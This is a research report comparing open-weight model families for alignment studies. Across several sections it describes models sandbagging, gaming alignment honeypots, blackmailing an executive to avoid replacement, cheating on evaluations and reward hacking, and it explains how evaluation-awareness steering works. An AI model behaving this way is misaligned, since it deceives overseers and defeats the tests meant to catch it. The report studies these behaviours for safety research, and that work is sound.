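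Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether voiced awareness, where the model writes that it suspects a test, changes its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reports that covert misbehaviour increased when his team removed such remarks from a model's reasoning and fell when they inserted them. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports that the same kind of insertion and removal only slightly shifted the answers of eight open-weight reasoning models, but notes as a limitation that closed models may differ. This disagreement is what we would expect from the argument for strong models, but it does not prove that argument, because the two experiments also used different tests.

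The claim that weak models lack the relevant abilities is less well supported. AISI's team considered the hypothesis that only larger models could sandbag deliberately and discreetly. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reported in July 2025 that even the 8B version of Llama 3.1 did so when a prompt told it to imitate a very weak model. However, the model only had to carry out an idea that the prompt supplied, and deciding on its own to underperform would require more.

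Ability also does not predict some misbehaviour that models produce on their own. In July 2026 AISI published a count of attempts to cheat on its cyber evaluations. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and the more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than the others. AISI concluded that the details of training substantially affect cheating. The wording of a test can also affect whether models show awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on agentic misalignment scenarios, in which a model uses tools to work through a task and has a chance to do harm, and found that most voiced almost no such awareness. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

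A small model is often good enough for studying a mechanism. With a model organism, the researcher can test a method against a known answer. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained partly on documents saying that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code during evaluation but not in real use. The researchers could then check whether their intervention made the model write code as it would in real use, and it did. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a similarly controlled study of Llama 3.1 8B. An internal direction identified prompts framed as tests with a score of about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it did not pick out the sabotage.

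Researchers need a capable model when they want to know whether a behaviour arises without being deliberately introduced, or whether a method still works on a model whose behaviour nobody designed. How capable an open-weight model can be depends on how far open-weight models as a whole lag behind closed ones.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures the gap as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier release of leading closed models that performed about equally well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

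AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The second was a longer attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

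Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, sees the wider gap on the long test as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. That would be a problem for alignment research, because scheming is a long task. AISI is more cautious because it has fewer test networks than narrow tasks, and it cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it failed to keep track of a long plan.

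CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered more subjects. CAISI found that the model's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI combined results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult the questions are and how able the test-takers are together. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task.

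The separate scores, in percent, show why a single figure for the gap can mislead.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
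| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive | Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | Not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the science and mathematics questions at the top, GLM-5.2 is almost indistinguishable from the closed models. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it got about half of Mythos Preview's score. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but on CAISI's own uncontaminated software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Leaked test questions, or tuning aimed at public benchmarks, could explain the difference. A team that chooses a starting model from public leaderboards could easily overestimate the model's ability.

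A lag in months also doesn't show how far behind an open-weight model is in capability. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 at hacking. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 could therefore be four months behind and still score well under half of what Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench.

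Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, closed some of that gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench it scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%, but in none of the 41 tasks did it gain the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of exploit. The leading models did so in 20 tasks on average. The joint estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, where CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, so a difference of a few points means little.

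Results from biology are similar. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3, whose coding scores rival those of Mythos, performed at about the level of Opus 4.6 on the company's drug-development and molecular biology tests. K3's reasoning also referred constantly to a "grader", even when there was none. Such a model is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour but could be very useful for studying evaluation awareness.

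AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and this applies quite strongly to deception. A model's behaviour can change a lot within one generation. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that earlier Claude models voiced awareness of being evaluated in 1% to 3% of behavioural audits and Sonnet 4.5 in 10% to 15%, while Mythos acted on such awareness without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Open-weight models that are half a year behind could therefore lack the very behaviour that a government team wants to study.

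### How far Olmo trails the open-weight models

The capability gap between Olmo and the other downloadable models is harder to measure, because neither institute included Olmo in these comparisons. It is competitive with models of similar size. In the Olmo team's own tests, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored higher than Qwen 3 32B on a 2025 mathematics competition and about ten points lower on graduate-level science questions. Gemma 3 27B, which does not reason at length before it answers, was far behind both at mathematics. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5. Golechha and colleagues treated gpt-oss as a more capable family than Olmo.

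The gap to the largest Chinese models is much wider. Olmo 3.1 Think scored below 60% on the science questions, while GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% in CAISI's tests, although the two evaluators may have used different versions and settings. GLM-5.2's results suggest that the gap would be wider on long tasks and unfamiliar software than on short-answer questions. The largest K2 Horizon model might narrow the gap if its developers complete the release.

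Even so, Olmo is capable enough for some work on evaluation awareness. AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire found that newer open-weight models voice awareness of being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* follows up on this finding by tracking voiced awareness through the model's training stages. It finds a large jump between the base model and the first 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, which suggests the model may learn to remark on tests from the example answers it is trained on. Nobody outside Z.ai can trace GLM's training in this way.

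### GLM-5 and the blackmail test

AISI's work on GLM-5 is the clearest case of a government team choosing an open-weight model for its behaviour. Z.ai released the 744-billion-parameter model in February 2026. It was good at planning for an open model, and beat all the others in Z.ai's own run of Vending-Bench 2, where a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Bloom, who runs AISI's Model Transparency workstream, lists two studies of GLM-5: *We found an open weight model that games alignment honeypots*, from 16 March 2026, and *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, from 10 April.

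A honeypot is a test that gives a model an apparently real opportunity to misbehave. Both studies used Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment scenario, in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and discovers compromising information about him. The model can then use this information to blackmail him. A model games the test if it refrains only because it suspects it is being tested.

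In March the team reported signs that GLM-5 was gaming such honeypots. One way to look for gaming is to compare responses in which a model mentions being tested with those in which it does not. The team also examined Kimi K2.5, which mentioned being tested in about a quarter of its responses to the blackmail scenario and blackmailed at similar rates whether or not it did. Kimi K2.5's trillion parameters were therefore not enough to produce gaming.

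This comparison is weakened by the fact that a model can recognise a test without saying so. Kimi K2.5 mentioned a test in only about 7% of responses to a different scenario, about a funding email. The model may have been less suspicious there, or the scenario may have been so plainly artificial that the model didn't need to reason about it. Its written remarks don't show which explanation is right.

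Steering offers a more direct test. The researcher takes two contrasting sentences, such as one describing a safety evaluation and one describing real use, and records the model's internal activations for each. At a given layer, the steering vector is

v = h(real use) − h(evaluation),

where h stands for the activations. While the model is answering, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to its activations at that layer:

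h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If pushing towards "real use" makes a model blackmail more often, a natural conclusion is that suspicion of a test had made blackmail less frequent.

Anthropic had used this method on its own models. AISI's team repeated it on GLM-5 and, like Anthropic, steered at all layers at once. The fullest account outside the original post is Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, but the site labels it as AI-generated, so its details deserve some caution. According to that account, the team also tested the model on mathematics and tool use to make sure that steering had not simply broken it.

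As controls, the team made vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics, such as a woman placing a book on the bottom shelf versus the top shelf. The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector made to suppress evaluation awareness. GLM-5 typically blackmailed the executive when the team steered it towards the bottom shelf, but when they steered it towards the top shelf, it often said that it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail him.

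If steering with a vector about shelves can make a model blackmail, an increase in blackmail after steering towards "real use" does not show that evaluation awareness was responsible. Stronger steering also did not always produce a larger change, and a single vector could reduce both how often the model remarked on being tested and how often it blackmailed when it made no such remark. Smith reports that the team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real gaming, but wanted more work before anyone relied on them. In a preliminary result, vectors that changed what the model thought the test measured seemed at least as effective as those that hid the test.

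Anthropic had not seen the same problem. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, which says that steering against one evaluation-awareness vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and that random controls had substantially smaller effects. Claude may respond to steering differently from GLM-5. Anthropic also measured behaviour across automated audits, while AISI used one scenario with a stark choice, where a small disturbance might change the outcome. The type of control may matter too, because a vector made from two real sentences could disturb a model more than a random one. AISI could investigate by trying its book vector on Claude, but it would need the model's weights or Anthropic's help.

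The vectors may also encode more than researchers intend. In a discussion of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, which describes a similar experiment on a Qwen model, one reader suggested that Qwen had learned to associate the word "human" with honest and cooperative conduct. Steering away from a human evaluator would then also steer away from good behaviour. The bookshelf vector's effect on GLM-5 has no such simple explanation and is still not understood.

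Olmo 3 could have replaced GLM-5 for part of the work. A team could make shelf vectors for it in an afternoon and see how much they change its behaviour, and a large effect would be a useful warning. But the replication also needed a model that would sometimes blackmail and sometimes refrain, apparently depending on whether it suspected a test, without having been trained to do so. AISI found that pattern in GLM-5 but did not find it in Kimi K2.5, which is more than thirty times the size of the largest Olmo model. Olmo mentions tests, but this alone would not give the researchers a behaviour for steering to uncover.

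A team could have trained Olmo to behave differently under evaluation, but that would have tested whether steering can remove an artificial behaviour, which other researchers had already shown. And if the control vectors had disrupted a 32B model, Anthropic could reasonably have replied that small models are easier to disrupt, an objection that is much weaker for GLM-5.

### Memory, cost and repeated runs

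The price of a larger model starts with memory. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes (GB):

- 7B: 7 × 2 = 14 GB
- 32B: 32 × 2 = 64 GB
- 744B: 744 × 2 = 1,488 GB

Full fine-tuning needs about eight times as much memory. With the standard method, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that steady the training. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the 7B model, 512 GB for the 32B and 11,904 GB for the 744B.

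The table converts these figures into the number of Nvidia H100 processors needed, with 80 GB of memory each. It leaves out the working memory for the text being processed, so the real requirements are higher.

| Model | Memory to hold | H100s to hold | Memory to fine-tune | H100s to fine-tune | Simultaneous fine-tuning runs on 160 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 1 | 112 GB | 2 | 80 |
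| 32B | 64 GB | 1 | 512 GB | 7 | 22 |
| 744B | 1,488 GB | 19 | 11,904 GB | 149 | 1 |

A day of fine-tuning costs $96 for the 7B model, $336 for the 32B and $7,152 for the 744B, at the Olmo team's rate of $2 per processor-hour. Twenty such runs cost $1,920, $6,720 and $143,040.

Comparing processor counts somewhat overstates the cost of the larger run. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does roughly 1.25 times as much calculation per token as a 32B model that uses all of its parameters. If 149 processors worked as efficiently as seven, the larger run would finish much sooner and cost only about 25% more. But processors spread over many machines spend time waiting for one another, so the true cost ratio probably lies between 1.25 and 21. The team must also have all 149 processors at once before it can start.

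A team can reduce the cost of training by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, known as an adapter. If the adapter is 1% of the model's size, the 744B model needs 1,488 GB for the frozen weights and about 119 GB for the adapter, which together fit on 21 processors. Training only an adapter limits how far the model can change, which may matter when the study is about that change. Reinforcement learning adds to the cost because the model has to write many long answers during training, and full fine-tuning with a drift penalty usually requires a second, frozen copy of the starting model, which takes another 1,488 GB.

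Repeated runs matter because identical training can give very different results. AISI's two document runs of Olmo 7B differed by 26 percentage points on the colleague-framing test. Two runs are too few to estimate variation well, but these imply a standard deviation of about 18 points (26 ÷ √2). The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, from 13 points with two runs to about 4 with twenty. A team that can afford twenty runs of a 7B model could therefore detect a 15-point effect fairly reliably, whereas one run of a 744B model would give it no way to estimate how much the result would vary.

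Steering avoids most of this expense because the weights do not change. The team has to hold the model in memory and generate answers, and testing another vector or strength takes only the time to generate more answers. Storing the weights in 8 bits halves the memory they need, so GLM-5 fits on ten H100s, with little room to spare. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in 8 bits on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that the compression had not seriously harmed performance. UK AISI estimates that, at list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with Opus 4.6.

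## How the choice of model family changes the result

A finding from training one model may not hold for language models in general, because developers use different data and training methods. If an alignment team picks Qwen because earlier papers used it, any peculiarities of Qwen's training can affect the team's results, usually without the team knowing what they are. The clearest example comes from research on mathematical reasoning, where a program can mark the answers.

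### Qwen and the random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the reward matters in reinforcement learning. It used GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each question. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Normally a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

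The researchers also tried four worse rewards. The first went to the answer that the untrained model gave most often, the second to any answer written inside the required box, and the third only to answers that matched a known wrong one. The fourth was assigned by coin toss.

Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. The most-common-answer reward raised it by 27.1 points, the wrong-answer reward by 24.1, the coin toss by 21.4 and the box reward by 13.8.

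The same training did little for other families. OLMo 2 7B improved clearly only with correct rewards and stayed roughly flat with the wrong-answer and random ones, while Llama models mostly gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that use very little supervision and had worked well on Qwen, and found that they often failed on other models. Someone who had tested those methods only on Qwen could reasonably have concluded that they worked in general.

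Part of the explanation lies in how Qwen2.5-Math solves problems. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code and simply made up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than its answers in plain language. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. The researchers also forced several models to begin with a sentence about solving the problem in Python, with these results on MATH-500, in percent:

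| Model | Answers with code, usual prompt | Score, usual prompt | Score, forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 98.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

Only the maths model in this table benefited. The general Qwen model of the same size and generation lost 19 points, so a model's family only roughly predicts how it will respond. The use of code does not fully explain the gains either. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the box reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math, but the wrong-answer reward still helped it just as much on MATH-500.

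How a coin toss can strengthen any habit at all is less obvious, since its effects should cancel out. In February 2026 Shao and colleagues revised their paper and attributed the gains to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can move the model. For each token, the algorithm sets a band around the old probability:

(1 − ε) × p(old) ≤ p(new) ≤ (1 + ε) × p(old).

Under random rewards, clipping on balance pushes a probability back up if it falls below the band and back down if it rises above it. If ε is 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it in either direction. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already very likely to write, which was often useful code in Qwen2.5-Math and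 often something less useful in other models.

### Had Qwen seen the test?

A simpler explanation is that Qwen had memorised the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to complete it. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model reproduced the missing 40% word for word. AMC and AIME are school mathematics competitions.

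| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. It did not manage this on the 2025 problems, which is persuasive evidence that it had memorised MATH-500. If it were just good at guessing how a mathematics problem ends, it should have done well on both sets.

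Wu and colleagues then tested whether memorisation also explained the gains from random rewards. They generated arithmetic expressions at random, so that no model could have seen them, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse. The researchers concluded that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, was the main cause of Qwen's gains on MATH-500.

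This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in more than their novelty, and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses because the model rarely got every decimal right. Random rewards might have failed because the model had no useful habit for this task that training could strengthen.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises the question of why the model scored only about 49% before training if it had already learned the answers. Wu and colleagues give a partial answer. Qwen's base models score much worse when questions come in the official chat format, which they had not learned to handle. Much of the apparent gain only returned Qwen2.5-Math to its score without that format. In a critique of *Spurious Rewards* and other papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should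 at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

### Random rewards can raise Olmo's scores too

The debate was still unresolved in late 2026. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) acknowledges possible contamination in Qwen2.5-Math but argues that its own training problems were clean, because Alibaba does not list the datasets they came from among its sources. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because they can read the list but cannot search the data itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes three competing explanations (clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model) and calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts and settings.

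In the most informative reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from many points in the training of OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model. They gave each checkpoint 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

Early in pretraining, neither reward helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the others did much worse. The effect did not last. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded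 10 points at only three checkpoints.

Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and a later one from mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. This was to rule out that the later checkpoint improved only because it wrote better answers. When the answers came from the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9, so something in the model itself had changed between the two.

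These results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to contamination, because the problems were new. They also undermine the simple contrast between Qwen, which improves with random rewards, and Olmo, which doesn't. The developer, architecture and size stayed the same, yet the gain from random rewards went from almost nothing to large within a short stretch of training. Comparing one Qwen model with one Olmo model therefore partly compares where each developer happened to stop training.

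New problems can still resemble those a model was trained on. OLMo 2's mid-training data includes material aimed at particular tasks, and may contain many problems of the same style. A researcher can remove such problems from Olmo's data, repeat the mid-training and see whether random rewards still work, but she can only infer what Qwen was trained on from its answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some models seem to have learned from copies of test problems with only the numbers changed, and that this is very difficult to prove from outside.

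*What Should We Remove?* (2026) searched 16 open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning (about 1.67 million items) for overlaps with 1,949 questions from six tests. On collections not used to tune it, the existing cleaning method found 98.2% of the known overlaps, and 98.1% of the overlaps it flagged were real. But these collections are for the last stage of training, and a leak can happen much earlier. When the Olmo team ran its random-reward control, which brought no gains, it also checked its reinforcement learning problems against Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data. Mao and colleagues saw large gains from random rewards in some mid-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B as well, so such gains are a reason to investigate but do not establish a leak.

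### Alignment results in more than one family

Alignment experiments are more vulnerable to this problem than mathematics is, because deception has no answer key. Some alignment results hold across several model families. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one company's data.

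The strength of the effect is harder to compare across families, because the rate also depends on the fine-tuning data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, with 1,344 answers from each. The rates of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. An eight-point gap between Qwen and Llama would therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the families unless both were fine-tuned on the same examples and the same judge marked their answers.

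Reward hacking results have carried over less consistently between model families. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to hack even after researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of a similar size. A safety team that had used only Llama might have concluded that the danger was small. The review also notes that a model too weak to find an exploit is never rewarded for using it, so this resistance can reflect a lack of ability as well as a disposition not to hack. AISI saw a similar split when its document-trained Olmo models learned to hack and gpt-oss did not.

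*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) used three models from the start: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers made each one sandbag on multiple-choice science questions in four different ways, for 48 model organisms in total. They hypothesized that early layers encode an intention to underperform along one direction in the model's internal signals, and that a later layer uses it when choosing the answer. If so, resetting that direction to its honest value at the right layer should restore the model's full ability.

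For three of the four methods, this worked in 28 of 33 runs, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. It failed at every layer for the fourth method, which spreads the change over many layers, but another intervention restored full ability there in all three models. The pooled figure doesn't show how results differ between families. Each model had 11 runs, so the five failures could be spread across the models or could all belong to one, whose success rate would then be 6 out of 11. Still, the intervention works on Chinese, American and French weights, at least for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that researchers had made to sandbag.

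### Lie detectors and the choice of Llama

AISI's work on lie detection shows that the starting model can undermine an experiment before any detector is tested. To lie, a model has to say something while believing the opposite. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may produce it as a reflex, so a detector that finds no lie in it may be correct.

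The researchers suspect that the starting model is part of the problem. Many of the earlier organisms came from Llama 3.3 70B, which did poorly in their tests of whether a model can report on itself. They trained 13 new ones from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer, and kept the designs whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. Some of these models believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. One of them still chose feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, which suggests that it held the belief. The Qwen organisms carried such beliefs over to new tasks much more consistently than the older organisms.

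The comparison shows that a result about lie detectors can depend on which developer's weights the lying model was built from. It does not isolate the effect of model family, because the Qwen models are also newer, reason at length and went through different training.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. One was a language model that read the written reasoning, two were probes on internal activations, and the fourth used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. The rank correlations between detector performance and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means identical rankings, so much of the variation between models had other causes.

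The three detectors that did not read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained organisms, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies in the corresponding starting models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The reasoning judge scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed their lies. The finding about prompted lies is fairly general because it covers 31 models, while the finding about trained lies comes from two generations of one Chinese family.

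### The AISI and FAR.AI auditing game

AISI had met the same limitation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues), a study it published in December 2025 with FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation. A red team of three or four people prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task once the red team switched the restriction off, which proved that it was underperforming and had not simply lost the ability. The benign models could behave oddly in other ways, so that auditors who treated any odd behaviour as evidence of sandbagging would misclassify them.

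The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three benign models sandbaggers. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model benign.

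The most useful result was that training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the benign models, so the researchers could not identify the sandbagging models by a rise in score. They therefore recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging before a test, but consider it less reliable for detecting sandbagging.

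Taylor and colleagues made both sandbaggers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and say that this limits how general their findings are. This matters most for the positive result. One demonstration may be enough because of how Llama stores what it has learned, or because sandbagging trained into a model by a red team is shallower than sandbagging the model develops by itself. The game's results do not show which explanation is right. Cooney and colleagues later included the game's model organisms among those that may not hold the beliefs they appear to lie about, but this matters less for a test of underperformance than for a test of lying. The blue team's failure is easier to generalise, because failure on one model family is enough to show that the auditors' methods are unreliable. However, the game had only one blue team and ten model organisms, including those in a practice round, so it gives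 no useful estimate of how often auditors would fail.

### Repeating a result in another family

Shao et al. and Wu et al. both recommend testing on several model families. For an alignment team, this usually means running the same experiment on models such as Olmo, Llama and Qwen.

If the results agree across model families, the finding probably does not depend on one developer's data or chat format. Agreement is weaker evidence about closed models, which may be much more capable and have gone through post-training that no downloadable model has had. It is also weak evidence when the experiment forces the outcome, which may happen when researchers train the same narrow behaviour into every model.

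When two model families give different results, either something about the starting model matters or the difference is noise. A team that had run one Olmo and one Qwen model could easily have mistaken the variation across Mao and colleagues' identical runs for a difference between families. Even when the difference is real, two families differ in so many ways that comparing them seldom identifies the cause. It makes sense to repeat the run within each family first, then compare families, and then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Published checkpoints are most valuable for this last step.

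All this assumes that the families are independent tests, and distillation makes them less so. A distilled model may share habits with its source, including ways of reasoning about tests or refusing requests. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If results from any two of n families have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

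independent ones. Three unrelated families count as three. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.5, and with a correlation of 1 they count as one. The real value of ρ is hard to estimate from so few families, and it probably varies from one behaviour to another.

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 partly on Qwen's answers, so if the two models recognise a safety test in the same way, Olmo may have learned this from Qwen. A team could test this by retraining Olmo from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, leaving out Qwen's answers. The resulting model would probably be less capable, and the web pages used in pretraining may still contain text by other AI systems. Outsiders can't run this test on two open-weight families that may have trained on each other's output.

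## What the licences permit and whether new releases will follow

A team that repeats an experiment on Olmo, Llama and Kimi works under three different licences. For each model, the team needs permission to modify the weights and publish the result. The published model will often lie, cheat or underperform on purpose, so a ban on harmful uses could be an obstacle, even though few companies would notice it. Many experiments also train one model on text from another, so the licence has to allow that too. For example, a large model may write the synthetic documents that teach a small one about reward hacking. The permission also has to last, since follow-up work may continue for years.

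### The terms compared

Apache 2.0 and MIT are general software licences, written long before language models. Moonshot AI, Meta and Google wrote the other three licences in the table for their own models.

| Licence | Models | Publishing altered weights | Training other models on outputs | Limits on purpose | How the rights can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Olmo, Pythia, gpt-oss, Gemma 4, most Qwen | Allowed, with the licence, existing notices and a note of the changes | No restriction | None | Irrevocable, but patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit over the model |
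| MIT | Recent DeepSeek and GLM | Allowed, with the copyright notice and licence | No restriction | None | No termination clause |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Allowed, with the copyright notice and licence | No restriction | Lawful use; extra duties for large businesses | No termination clause |
| Llama Community License | Llama 3.2; close variants for 3.3 and 4 | Allowed, with the agreement, a notice file, "Built with Llama" and a name starting with "Llama" | Allowed, but the name of any published model must start with "Llama" | Separate use policy | On breach, or if the user sues anyone claiming that Llama infringes its rights |
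| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 3 and earlier | Allowed, if the publisher binds recipients to Google's restrictions | Allowed, but a model trained to imitate Gemma comes under the same terms | Separate prohibited-use policy | On breach |

Licence terms can differ between versions of the same model family. Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, but Gemma 3, which many published experiments use, remains under its earlier, more restrictive terms. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* lists Kimi K2.5, one of the models AISI used in the blackmail test, under a modified MIT licence that is less restrictive than K3's.

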